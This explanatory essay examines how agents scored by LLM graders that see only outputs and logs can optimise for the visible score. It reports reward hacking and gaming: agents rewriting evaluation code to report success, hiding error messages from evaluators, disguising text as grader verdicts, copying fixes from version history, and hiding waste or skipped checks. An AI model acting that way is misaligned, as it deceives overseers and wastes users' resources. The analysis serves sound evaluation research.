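# Teaching to the test when LLM graders score only outputs and logs

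## What an LLM grader sees, and what teaching to the test means

An LLM grader is a large language model that reads evidence about another model's work and returns a score or a verdict. Developers also call it an LLM judge, an evaluator or a verifier. They use one to judge qualities that a simple script cannot, such as whether a research report covers its subject or whether code is readable. More and more of that work comes from agents, language models that carry out a task in steps using tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. An agent may take thousands of steps, and the grader usually sees only some of what happened.

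Teaching to the test, a phrase from schools, means raising a score by concentrating on what is measured at the expense of what the score was meant to indicate. The phrase fits agents graded by an LLM because their score depends only on the outputs and logs the grader sees. A skipped check or an hour of wasted computation does not lower the score if it does not appear in them.

### One run, from task to score

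In an example task from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a coding agent has to fix a login check that accepts an empty password. The agent starts with the instruction, a set of tools and any standing prompt its developers wrote. The model writes some reasoning and requests an action, such as opening a file. The harness, the software that runs the agent, carries out the request and returns the result, and the loop repeats. The model may try a patch, see a test fail, discard the patch and try another. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes loops that run from a handful of calls to thousands of steps, some with sub-agents or parallel branches. The loop ends when the agent judges the task finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. It leaves one or more artifacts, in this case a code change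 and a closing message.

The grader may also get a log, and its reliability depends on who wrote it. The harness can record every tool call as it passes the call on. The agent can also write its own account, in a progress file or in the closing message, but that account may be wrong. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by telling the customer that the flight is booked, which it can do whether or not the database contains a reservation.

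Harness logs have gaps too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that operate websites and desktop software, points out that logs may omit screenshots, tool responses, timestamps or changes of state, and that nobody can then diagnose the run. One logged command can also start a program that runs for hours and prints a single line.

From all this the harness passes a selection, the view, to the grader. In Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, the selection is narrow unless somebody widens it. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, the built-in grader by default receives the original question, the final answer, a criterion and some instructions. The full message history is an option that the evaluator has to switch on. The grader reasons in writing and closes with a verdict of correct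 or incorrect, which the software extracts and turns into a number. (If nobody names a grader model, Inspect falls back on the model under evaluation, which then marks its own work.)

The criterion may be a single sentence or a longer rubric, a written list of criteria that often carry weights. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the usual score as a weighted sum:

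r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

Here x is the task, y the response, cₖ one criterion, s the grader's score on that criterion and wₖ its weight. Suppose a rubric for the login repair gives correctness a weight of 0.5, readability 0.3 and the explanation 0.2, and the grader awards 1, 0.8 and 0.5. The total is 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.84. Now suppose one agent reached that patch and closing message in two edits, and another reached the same ones in forty. If y holds only the patch and the message, both runs have the same expected score, because nothing else about the runs enters the sum. The differences between the runs are hidden process, meaning parts of the work that the grader doesn't see.

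How much stays hidden depends on the view.

| View | What the grader receives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Final reply | The closing message, usually with the original question | Whether the message is true of the files or database; every step on the way; cost |
| Artifact | A file, a code change, a report or the final state of a system | Discarded attempts; checks the agent ran or skipped; side effects elsewhere; cost |
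| Actions and results | Tool calls and what they returned | The reasons for each step; work inside a program that one call started; whatever the harness failed to capture |
| Full log with visible reasoning | All of the above, plus the reasoning the model wrote out | Computation that never became text; unlogged work; exact cost, unless somebody measured it |
| Metered resource use | Counts of turns, tool calls, tokens or seconds | Whether the result is any good; what the spending achieved; resources outside the meter |

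Existing benchmarks for computer-use agents mostly fall in the top two rows. Among those Dong and colleagues examined, AssistantBench compares an answer from the open web with a reference answer, OSWorld inspects the final state of a virtual machine, and WorkArena checks records in ServiceNow, a business-software platform. These checkers are largely scripts, but an LLM grader given the same evidence would miss the same things.

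Teams often measure an agent's resource use without counting it toward the grade. Anthropic's login example lists turns, tool calls, tokens and latency as tracked metrics, separately from the graders. In a companion example about a customer refund, one of the graders sets a limit of ten turns, so a longer conversation can lower the agent's score.

Developers often limit what a grader sees on purpose. Anthropic advises them to grade what an agent produced instead of the path it took. Agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee, and a grader that requires one sequence of tool calls will fail those approaches. Kirgis and colleagues argue, by contrast, that outcomes alone cannot support the conclusions people draw from them.

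### How a score comes to shape a model

The simplest way to use a score is to select the highest-scoring option. A developer can generate several answers to one question and keep the one that scores best, or run several models through a benchmark and adopt the winner. This changes what users receive without changing any model. Kirgis and colleagues note that benchmark scores now shape decisions about release, funding and deployment, so this kind of selection affects much more than a single product team's work.

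Developers also rewrite prompts until the score goes up. Anthropic warns, based on its own work on web search, that a test covering only cases where an agent should search can produce an agent that searches for almost everything. Its team added questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple, and still needed many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests.

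In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. In the standard form that Shan and Shao give, training maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. The score can also determine which of two responses is labelled better, and the model then trains on those preferences. Training on scores can apply far more optimisation pressure than a person editing a prompt, because the adjustment repeats automatically over many attempts.

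Teaching to the test can happen only when something responds to the scores. If a grader misjudges a thousand archived runs and nobody selects, revises or trains on the results, the scores are wrong but the agent doesn't change.

### A trial in Kenyan schools

The phrase "teaching to the test" has a contested history in schools. Phelps's account of its use as a pejorative begins with the American "Lake Wobegon" scandal of the 1980s, when John Cannell, a physician, discovered that every state giving nationally normed tests claimed its pupils were above average, which is impossible. Many educators blamed high stakes for the inflated scores. Phelps calls this fallacious because the tests Cannell examined carried no stakes, and Cannell himself blamed cheating and lax security.

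A randomised trial is a better way to find out what stakes do, and Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) ran one in western Kenya. A Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 schools, drawn at random from 100. The prizes (suits, tea sets, bed linen) were worth between 21 and 43 percent of a typical month's salary. They depended on a school's average in the government's district exams, and the formula gave very low marks to any pupil who did not sit them. The charity also set an exam of its own that had no bearing on the prizes. The effects, as differences between prize schools and comparison schools, were these:

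| Outcome | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | +0.13 SD | +0.22 SD |
| Marks on the government exam | +0.05 SD | +0.14 SD |
| Marks on the charity's exam | +0.05 SD | −0.02 SD |
| Pupils sitting the government exam | +6.4 points | +7.0 points |
| Teacher attendance | −1.4 points | +0.2 points |
| Homework assigned | −4.5 points | −0.8 points |
| Extra preparation classes | +4.2 points | +7.4 points |

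SD stands for standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' marks spread, and points are percentage points. None of the differences in attendance or homework is statistically distinguishable from zero. Teachers in the area missed about one school day in five, and the prizes did not measurably change that. Headmasters did, however, report an increase in preparation classes.

Most of the gain on the formula came from more pupils taking the exam rather than from learning. A pupil who skipped the exam was given 15 out of 100 in most subjects and zero in English, while the average mark was 38. Getting one more pupil to take the exam therefore raised that pupil's contribution by about two standard deviations. Participation rose by seven percentage points, which accounts for 0.14 of the 0.22 standard deviation gain, or roughly two-thirds. The dropout rate did not change, so the extra candidates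 were children already enrolled.

Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said that the prizes had led them to set more homework, but their pupils' reports showed no increase. This discrepancy is relevant to anyone who relies on an agent's account of its own work.

The trial supports a limited conclusion. The gap between the two exams in year 2 is suggestive, but imprecisely estimated and not statistically significant. The charity's exam had also changed by then, from multiple choice to mostly fill-in-the-blank questions. Nothing outside the formula measurably got worse, so the teachers added narrow effort without visibly reducing other effort. In a similar trial in India by Muralidharan and Sundararaman, which Glewwe and colleagues cite, gains did spread to unfamiliar kinds of question and to subjects without bonuses. Still, the schools offered prizes were chosen at random, so the prizes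 caused the rise in the formula score. Phelps may be right about Cannell's tests, but in this trial the stakes changed what teachers did.

*Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) argued that the traditional ways of validating an educational test are inadequate for judging score gains once stakes are attached. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) likewise warns that evidence a test works when little depends on it does not show that it will work in an accountability system. The same caution plausibly applies to LLM graders. A grader's agreement with human experts on ordinary outputs is weak evidence that it will agree with them on outputs from a model trained against it.

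### Error, bias and tampering

Scores can be wrong for reasons unrelated to teaching to the test, and some of these errors are random. According to UK AISI's documentation, grader models often run with a setting that makes their output vary, so the grade for a borderline answer can change between runs. Averaging several grades of the same answer reduces this noise.

Averaging does not remove a bias that pushes every score the same way. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other faults, a checker that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95 percent. Dong and colleagues audited 150 runs recorded as failures on five benchmarks and judged 15.3 percent of those verdicts wrong.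 In 10.7 percent of the runs the checker had rejected a valid result, and in 4.7 percent the task was broken. The audit covered only failures, so it gives no rate for undeserved passes. These agents lost marks they had earned, which is close to the opposite of teaching to the test.

Bias in a grader can still lead to teaching to the test. If developers trained an agent against that overly strict checker, the agent would probably learn to print more decimals, which would raise its score without improving the research. That habit would be a change in the agent, whereas the strictness was already in the checker.

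Tampering interferes with the evaluation itself. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents rewrote evaluation code so that it reported success whatever they had done. A submission can also contain text meant to pass for the grader's verdict, and Inspect's default templates try to block this by marking off the submission with a random code generated after the agent has finished writing. In the Kenyan trial, teachers at one prize school colluded with the exam monitors to help pupils cheat, and the organisers disqualified the school for that year. The other schools broke no rule by holding extra classes and having more pupils sit the exam. Teaching to the test can occur even when nobody has tampered with the grader, the log is accurate and every mark is correct under the rubric.

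Some cases are borderline. Kirgis and colleagues report coding agents that found a later version of the codebase, with the bug already fixed, in the project's version history. Such an agent hasn't altered the evaluation, and its patch may be good. A grader that sees only the patch can't tell whether the agent found the fix in the version history or worked it out itself.

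## Why optimising a partial score neglects what it leaves out

A grader can respond to a difference between two runs only if the difference appears in its input. Let V(τ) be the input that the harness builds from a run τ. If two runs on the same task have V(τ) = V(τ′), the grader receives the same input for both, so its verdicts on them follow the same probability distribution. A more capable model would reason better about that input, but its verdicts on the two runs would still follow the same distribution.

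Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, applies this to a grader that reads only a customer's request and a support agent's final reply. An agent that issues a refund without the required eligibility check can send the same reply as an agent that did check. Mohammadi inserted faults into correct runs without changing the reply. With sampling randomness turned off, the grader gave the faulty run and the clean one the same verdict, confidence and reasons in all 151 pairs. Even a strict grader that fails many short replies would fail agents that ran the check as often as agents that skipped it.

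Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, trace the limit to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Roughly, processing a message cannot add information about its source. They also show that a narrow view is good enough if the situations it makes indistinguishable deserve the same verdict. For example, leaving out the number of attempts is harmless if that number should not affect the verdict. The inequality does not predict how many verdicts will be wrong, and Kumar and colleagues estimate no information quantities. It also assumes that the grader's view is fixed. Mohammadi excludes graders that have tools, retrieval or access to the environment's state, since they can fetch the missing evidence.

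### An agent that retries out of sight

Suppose an agent makes k independent attempts at a task in parallel, each with a 0.5 chance of success. It can tell which attempts worked, submits one of those and deletes the rest. A working submission is worth 10 to the people running the agent and each attempt costs them 1, so the expected net value is 10(1 − 0.5ᵏ) − k. The grader sees only whether the submission works.

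| Attempts | Expected score (chance of a success) | Value added by the last attempt, before its cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 2.50 | 5.50 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.25 | 5.75 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.63 | 5.375 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.04 | 1.96 |

The third attempt is worth making because it adds 1.25 for a cost of 1, but the fourth is not. The score rises with every attempt, so optimising it always favours one more. A developer who picked the eight-attempt agent over the three-attempt agent would gain 12 points of measured success but lose about two-thirds of the net value. At ten attempts, the net value is slightly negative.

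These numbers depend on the stakes. If a success were worth 1,000, even a ninth attempt would raise the net value. They also depend on the agent starting all its attempts at once. An agent that tries one at a time, up to eight, and stops at the first success has the same 0.996 chance of succeeding but makes only about two attempts on average, so its net value is 7.97. Every successful submission from either agent can look identical to the grader, and the two agents' average scores are the same.

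### Two tasks, one of them measured

Economists have long studied this problem in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, at a private cost C that rises more and more steeply with effort. The employer receives a benefit B from the effort but observes only noisy signals of it. The worker's pay is a fixed wage plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. Because workers dislike risk, noisy measurement makes a high rate expensive for the employer.

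Their example is a teacher who teaches basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which it does not. When the teacher does some of both, the best rate for the measured task is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task's marginal cost rises, and C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. The denominator accounts for risk, where r is the worker's risk aversion and σ₁² is the noise in the test.

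The numerator accounts for how paying for one task changes effort on the other. The worker puts effort into each task until its marginal cost equals its pay, so each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of effort on thinking skills, each worth B₂ to the employer. If B₁ = B₂ = 1, there is no noise, and C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the best rate is 0.5, even though the measured task is worth 1 and the employer measures it perfectly. If C₁₂ is negative, so that work on one task makes the other easier, the best rate rises, reaching 1.5 when C₁₂/C₂₂ is −0.5.

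Sometimes it is best to offer no incentive for the part of a job that can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a building contractor whose punctuality is measurable and whose attention to detail is not. They assume that the job is worthless without some attention to detail, that the contractor's cost depends only on total hours, and that the contractor will work some hours without extra incentive. Any bonus for punctuality then makes time spent on it pay more than time spent on detail, so the contractor spends no time on detail and the job is worth nothing. Under a fixed fee, the contractor doesn't mind how the hours are divided and will follow the client's instructions. A penalty for punctuality fails too, because the contractor stops being punctual and works fewer hours. The fixed fee is best even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

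Language models don't earn wages, and risk aversion is not an obvious description of them. The substitution between tasks carries over more easily. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, restate it for an agent with a fixed budget of effort to spread over several qualities. The people running the agent attach a true weight wᵢ to quality i, the evaluation gives it a weight rᵢ, and the agent behaves as if its weights were

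λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality the evaluation measures, and (1 − λ)wᵢ for one it does not.

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, represents how far the evaluation, rather than any good habits the model already has, drives behaviour. An unmeasured quality always has the lowest effective weight relative to its true weight. If effort has diminishing returns and every quality gets some, the agent gives each unmeasured quality less than the ideal amount. This follows because if the quality with the lowest relative weight received more effort than it should, every other quality would too, and the total would exceed the budget.

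For a model, a weaker incentive would mean giving the score less weight in training, or training less against it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed fee works only because their contractor will do some unmeasured work unprompted. By analogy, weakening the incentive helps only if the model already has good habits that the score doesn't measure.

Wang and Huang argue that the problem gets worse as agents get more tools. If a fixed share of tool pairs interact, the number of distinct qualities grows with the square of the number of tools, and an evaluation budget that grows more slowly covers a shrinking share of them. They may be right, but a count of qualities does not measure how much the uncovered ones matter. They also claim that a single overall score cannot solve the problem because it has only one dimension. This goes too far, since a single number equal to the true objective would cause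 no distortion. Distortion occurs when a score stays the same while something valuable gets worse.

### Objectives that omit attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how bad the outcome can get. Its model belongs to the same principal-agent family, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) notes, but has no wages or private costs. The state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each of them, but limited resources rule out having more of everything. A machine optimises a score that rises with J of these attributes (J < L) and ignores the rest.

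Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every ignored attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a scored attribute, which would increase the score, so the optimisation would not have finished. In the hidden retries example, the ignored attribute is unspent computation, so with a limit of eight attempts, optimisation ends with all eight used.

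Reaching a minimum need not be a disaster, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the outcome may not even be suboptimal. Their second theorem gives the conditions for serious harm. For any level of utility, however low, optimising an incomplete score eventually pushes utility below that level if two things hold:

- For every utility level, the states that are both feasible and at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
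- At least one ignored attribute can fall far enough.

In the proof, the set of states that are still acceptable is compact, so one of them has the highest score. From that state, the machine can still raise its score by taking a little more from an ignored attribute, but this takes it outside the set. A machine that keeps improving its score must therefore eventually leave the acceptable set.

For agents, the size of the loss depends on the floor on the ignored attribute. With no limit on attempts, the net value in the retry example falls by nearly 1 with each new attempt and has no lower bound. A limit of eight attempts stops the fall at 1.96. Most real runs have some such limit, so the theorem's unbounded loss is a poor forecast when the ignored attribute is computation. It fits better where an agent can damage something outside the run, such as a customer's data, and the grader never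 checks for the damage.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose designer values four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The score covers only the first two. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly, while the score keeps improving.

### Feedback from an evaluator who sees part of the run

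The economic model and the attribute model both treat an omission as a missing term in the objective. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes an evaluator who cares about the right things but cannot observe all of them. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of runs and a model trains on their preferences. The evaluator gets partial observations of each run, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to choose the run with the higher expected value under that belief. The training algorithm treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything.

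Let J be the true average value of a policy, meaning the agent's rule for choosing actions, and let J_obs be the average value its runs appear to have. Lang and colleagues show that with unlimited comparisons, and observations that depend on the state without randomness, training favours the policy with the highest J_obs. Two kinds of error separate it from J. Overestimation, E⁺, is the amount by which a run looks better than it is, or zero if it doesn't. Underestimation, E⁻, is the amount by which a run looks worse than it is, again with a minimum of zero. Averaged over a policy's runs, they give two definitions, each relative to a reference policy:

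- *Deceptive inflation* is an increase in average overestimation together with an increase in J_obs.
- *Overjustification* is a decrease in average underestimation together with a decrease in J. The agent corrects an unfairly low impression of its work at the expense of the work.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour each week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the whole hour on it. The adviser ends up better informed, but the meeting is worse because it leaves no time to plan.

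Their theorem compares the policy that looks best with the policy that is best. If these differ, and each is suboptimal by the other's standard, the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on one identity:

average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J

The best-looking policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so the right-hand side is larger for it. The left-hand side must therefore be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

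The identity only adds up errors, so it does not depend on human psychology and holds for an LLM grader whenever its score and the true value are on the same scale. In the retry example, if the score is treated as an estimate of net value, a success adds 10 and hidden attempts subtract nothing. Three attempts then appear to be worth 8.75 but are worth 5.75, an overestimate of 3. Eight appear to be worth 9.96 but are worth 1.96, an overestimate of 8. Moving from three attempts to eight is deceptive inflation under the definition, although the agent has said nothing false. The definition does not require an intent to mislead.

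Lang and colleagues also analyse two cases where the evaluator reads a terminal log. In one, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its chips. The agent can add a standard instruction that discards error messages. When nothing about CUDA appears in the log, the evaluator has to guess whether the agent skipped installing CUDA or hid a failure. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely enough, the agent learns to hide errors.

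In the other case, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a numerical library. A successful NumPy installation normally prints nothing, but the agent can request a detailed log, which the evaluator would rather not read. In small simulations with a synthetic evaluator, the agent's behaviour depended on how likely the evaluator thought it was that a silent log meant success. When that probability was 0.9, the agent learned to skip NumPy altogether. When it was 0.1, the agent learned to install NumPy with the detailed log. The quiet installation was the best choice both times, so greater suspicion replaced one bad behaviour with another, at least in a toy setting where the agent has only a few actions to choose from.

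### Waste that is tolerated, rewarded or disguised

These models make different predictions about waste, depending on how the waste relates to the score.

Some waste has no effect on the score. The agent that starts eight attempts at once uses four times the resources of the one that stops at its first success, but both score 0.996, so optimising the score favours neither habit. Such waste can persist at whatever level earlier training left it, or drift, but there is no reason to expect it to grow steadily. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude it from part of their analysis by assuming an *efficient* optimiser, one that reduces an attribute the score leaves out only to raise the score. They need some such assumption because, without it, a machine could destroy a large amount of something valuable for a negligible gain, and the only safe policy in the worst case would be to switch it off at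 once.

Other waste raises the score. Going from three simultaneous attempts to eight adds 12 points of success, worth about 1.2, at a cost of 5. Selection and training both push towards this, and an efficient optimiser would do it too. The same pressure can lead to skipped checks. If a check takes time and the grader can't see it, skipping it raises the score by freeing time for work the grader can see. In these cases the theorems predict more hidden spending and fewer hidden precautions for as long as either raises the score.

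The agent may also put effort into looking efficient. Suppose the grader reads the log and deducts marks for every visible attempt. The agent could write a script that launches all eight attempts from one command, so that the log shows one step. It would then use the resources for all eight attempts, plus those needed to write the script. It might also use tokens on a closing message that describes a direct route to the answer. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a similar problem in firms, where workers can manipulate accounting figures. They note that if the manipulation wastes resources, the best incentive balances that waste against the real work the incentive encourages. Applied to LLM graders, the economic models imply that rewarding signs of efficiency in a log can increase total resource use, though this is a prediction rather than a demonstrated result.

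### When the argument fails

The argument is weakest when measured and unmeasured qualities improve together. A coding agent that reads the surrounding code before editing will probably write a better patch and cause fewer problems elsewhere, even if the grader checks only the patch. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, this is the case where C₁₂ is negative, so stronger incentives on the measured task help the unmeasured one. The Indian teacher trial fits this case, since gains spread to subjects without bonuses. Wang and Huang accept that such links reduce the distortion but argue that some neglect remains if any unmeasured quality is imperfectly tied to the measured ones. That seems right for hidden computation, which often rises with success.

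Weak optimisation may do no harm and can help. Going from one attempt to three raises both the score and the net value, and only later attempts reduce the value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this result. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. If the score covers the most sensitive attributes, weights them as the person would, and the optimiser is efficient, then any small enough change that raises the score also raises utility, because resources moved into the scored attributes gain more utility there than is lost elsewhere. The theorem does not establish how small the change must be in a real system, and the score alone does not show when the agent has passed that limit. Choosing the best of a few answers is more likely to stay within it than a long training run.

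Limits on context and time can also make waste lower the agent's score. A model that rereads the same file ten times fills up its context and may score lower because it has less room to solve the problem. Training then discourages the rereading even though no grader looks at it. The same applies when tasks share a limit. If the retrying agent has six attempts to divide between two equally valuable tasks, it gets the highest expected score by making three on each, which is also the best use of them. But it gets no credit for leaving attempts unused, so with eight it makes four on each, slightly more than is worthwhile. A limit therefore discourages waste that displaces scored work, but only caps waste that raises the score. It has no effect on the use of resources it doesn't count, such as those used by a job the agent starts on another machine.

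A grader could also compensate for what it can't see by knowing the agent. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if an evaluator knows the exact policy and how the environment works, and reasons perfectly from them. In the retry example, a grader that knew the agent always made eight attempts could subtract 8 from every result without seeing the attempts. It still could not tell an unusually wasteful run from a frugal one if both looked the same to it, but its average for the agent would be correct. Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. Training makes them harder to meet because it changes the agent's habits, so the grader's knowledge has to be updated.

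## What graders miss when evidence is left out

Measuring what a grader misses requires knowing which mistakes are there. Human labels are an uncertain guide because annotators miss mistakes too. Mohammadi instead simulates a customer-support desk where every run is either correct by design or contains exactly one known mistake.

The desk handles refund requests. A correct run has six steps: verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item, check eligibility, refund the authorised amount or escalate the case, and reply. The agent is a fixed script. To make a faulty run, the software edits one step of a correct run and replays it, so every tool result comes from the simulation. The refund tool pays out even if nobody has checked eligibility, as a real payment system would. The full set has 400 runs, 100 correct and 50 with each of six faults.

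A 14-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 graded the runs in two configurations. In the reply-only configuration, it read the customer's request and the final reply, then judged whether the reply resolved the request. In the step-checking configuration, it read the whole run and had instructions to compare each step with the procedure. Eight hand-written rules provided a third set of grades.

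| Fault | Changes the reply? | Caught by rules | Flagged by reply-only grader | Flagged by step-checking grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second order lookup in place of the policy lookup | No | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Policy lookup for an invented product code | No | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| Refund without the eligibility check | No | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| Refund of an unauthorised amount | No | 100% | 76% | 100% |
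| Early stop with a holding message | Yes | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Invented promise added to the reply | Yes | 0% | 50% | 18% |

The reply-only column reports recall, the share of faulty runs that a grader flags. In the first four rows, the reply is identical to the one in the clean run, so a grader limited to the reply had nothing to detect. Its recall of three-quarters on improper refunds therefore doesn't show that it can catch them.

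### Recall without detection

Mohammadi's remedy is to pair each faulty run with the clean run it came from and to compare the two flag rates:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

A grader that flags everything has perfect recall and a paired discrimination of zero. The reply-only grader also had a paired discrimination of zero on the four faults that leave the reply unchanged. The step-checking grader flagged all 200 runs with those faults and none of the 100 clean runs, for a paired discrimination of +1.00.

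The reply-only grader's recall of 34 to 76 percent came from its tendency to flag certain kinds of replies even when they were clean. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds but none of the 50 clean escalations involving an expired refund window, a non-refundable item or somebody else's order. Two of the faults can occur only where a refund is due, so runs with those faults were flagged at the high rate for refunds. When Mohammadi reran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model, recall on the four faults fell to between 20 and 26 percent, and discrimination stayed at zero.

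Sorting faults by severity does not fix the problem. The reply-only grader flagged 84 percent of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation and 45 percent of the others. The 84 percent overstates how well it detects serious faults, because more than half of those flags were on runs whose reply was identical to the clean one. With pairing, the figures fall to +0.39 and +0.05, and what remains comes entirely from the two faults that change the reply.

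Recall can be a very misleading measure of a grader. Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, received every step and an instruction to check them, and it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its recall was 99 percent, but its paired discrimination was about zero. Mohammadi tested only one prompt with this model, so the prompt, rather than the model's size, could have caused the failure.

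### The view and the instruction

The two configurations of the larger model differed both in what it saw and in what it was asked to do. Mohammadi separated the two effects by also running the other two combinations. Asking the model to check each step while showing it only the reply did not help it detect the four faults that leave the reply unchanged. Showing it every step but asking only about the reply gave a paired discrimination of +0.69 on those faults. It flagged all 100 refunds that lacked the eligibility check or had the wrong amount, 32 of the 50 lookups for an invented product code, and only 6 of the 50 redundant order lookups.

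The redundant lookup is the fault that most resembles waste. The call is valid and succeeds, but it returns information the agent already has, and it takes the place of reading the policy. The rules missed all 50 cases because no rule requires a particular order of calls. The step-checking grader caught all 50, but its prompt gave this mistake as an example of a wrong tool call, so the result shows that the grader can find a redundant step when told what to look for.

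Mohammadi later wrote a ninth rule that requires the expected sequence of calls. It caught every redundant lookup without flagging a clean run. But when the 14B model played the agent in 60 new episodes, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 episodes that the original checks had passed, mostly because the agent had escalated twice or escalated without an eligibility check. Some of these are real departures from the procedure, but others may be the kind of harmless variation that led Anthropic to advise against grading an agent's path.

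Those 60 episodes also limit what the main result can support. The original checks found 13 failures, all early stops, which change the reply. The reply-only grader flagged 11 of the 13 failures but also 18 of the 47 passing episodes. The step-checking grader raised fewer false alarms, flagging 4 passing episodes, but it caught only 6 of the failures. In the 7 it missed, the agent had stopped after looking up the order and sent a reply that read as if the problem were resolved, a pattern the fault injector never produces. The comparison is rough because the same model was both agent and grader, and the labels could not capture redundant lookups or invented promises.

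Except for the zero on unchanged replies, these percentages are specific to one simulated desk and one small model. The step-checking grader raised no false alarms in 100 runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6 percent. At that rate, if only one run in twenty were faulty, nearly half of the grader's flags could be wrong.

### A stronger grader without the source

A more capable grader might use general knowledge to make up for missing evidence. Kumar and colleagues tested this with text rather than agent runs. They gave each grader the same answer with and without the source material the answer was supposed to respect, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The graders were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17.

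One of their examples is a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded this reply three times without seeing the passages and found no error. When it was given the passages, it flagged the reply, because one of them gave a price range per square foot. Nothing in the reply itself is suspicious, and declining to guess would have been right if the passages had lacked the information.

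| Measure | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on RAGTruth, answers based on retrieved passages (three graders) | 0.185–0.217 | 0.336–0.476 |
| Share of the text of error-free RAGTruth answers flagged as wrong (three graders) | 73–80% | 25–57% |
| Balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, claims checked against documents (three graders) | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |
| Balanced accuracy on FRANK, news summaries (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.565 | 0.769 |

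F1 combines the share of real errors that a grader finds with the share of its complaints that are right. The strongest grader, Claude Opus 4.8, reached an F1 of 0.217 without the source, while a mid-tier grader with the source reached 0.336. Balanced accuracy is the average of a grader's accuracy on faulty items and its accuracy on sound items, so guessing gives 0.5. On the LLM-AggreFact claims, adding the document raised balanced accuracy by about 0.2, while changing the grader when the document was missing moved it by at most 0.022.

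Missing evidence produced false alarms as well as misses. On the news summaries, the grader without the article flagged 93 percent of the sentences that contained errors, but also 80 percent of the correct ones. Giving the grader the article cut false alarms to 31 percent and slightly lowered the share of errors it found. In training, a grader without the evidence would penalise sound work almost as often as bad work. Kumar and colleagues found that acting on such a grader's reports can make a system worse.

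Consistency checks were no substitute for the source. When the researchers added a tool that looked for contradictions within the answer, the share of errors found fell from 65 to 30 percent, because an answer can be internally consistent and still contradict its source. Giving the grader the source helped only a little with dialogue and summaries of long documents, and it made the grader worse on two sets of translations out of English.

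The paper comes from researchers at a company, Hosho, who committed their predictions to a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm that the predictions came before the results. They openly report that 32 of the 81 testable clauses they ran met their stated bar, and that most of the quantitative predictions from their theory failed. One headline figure, a 26-point gain in errors found, depends on a lenient method for matching complaints to marked errors. Under a strict method, the difference is about −3 points. The RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact rows above avoid that problem because they use the datasets' own scoring or labels. An agent's sources would be the web pages it read and the tool results it received. It is reasonable to expect a similar loss when a grader cannot see those, but this experiment did not test it.

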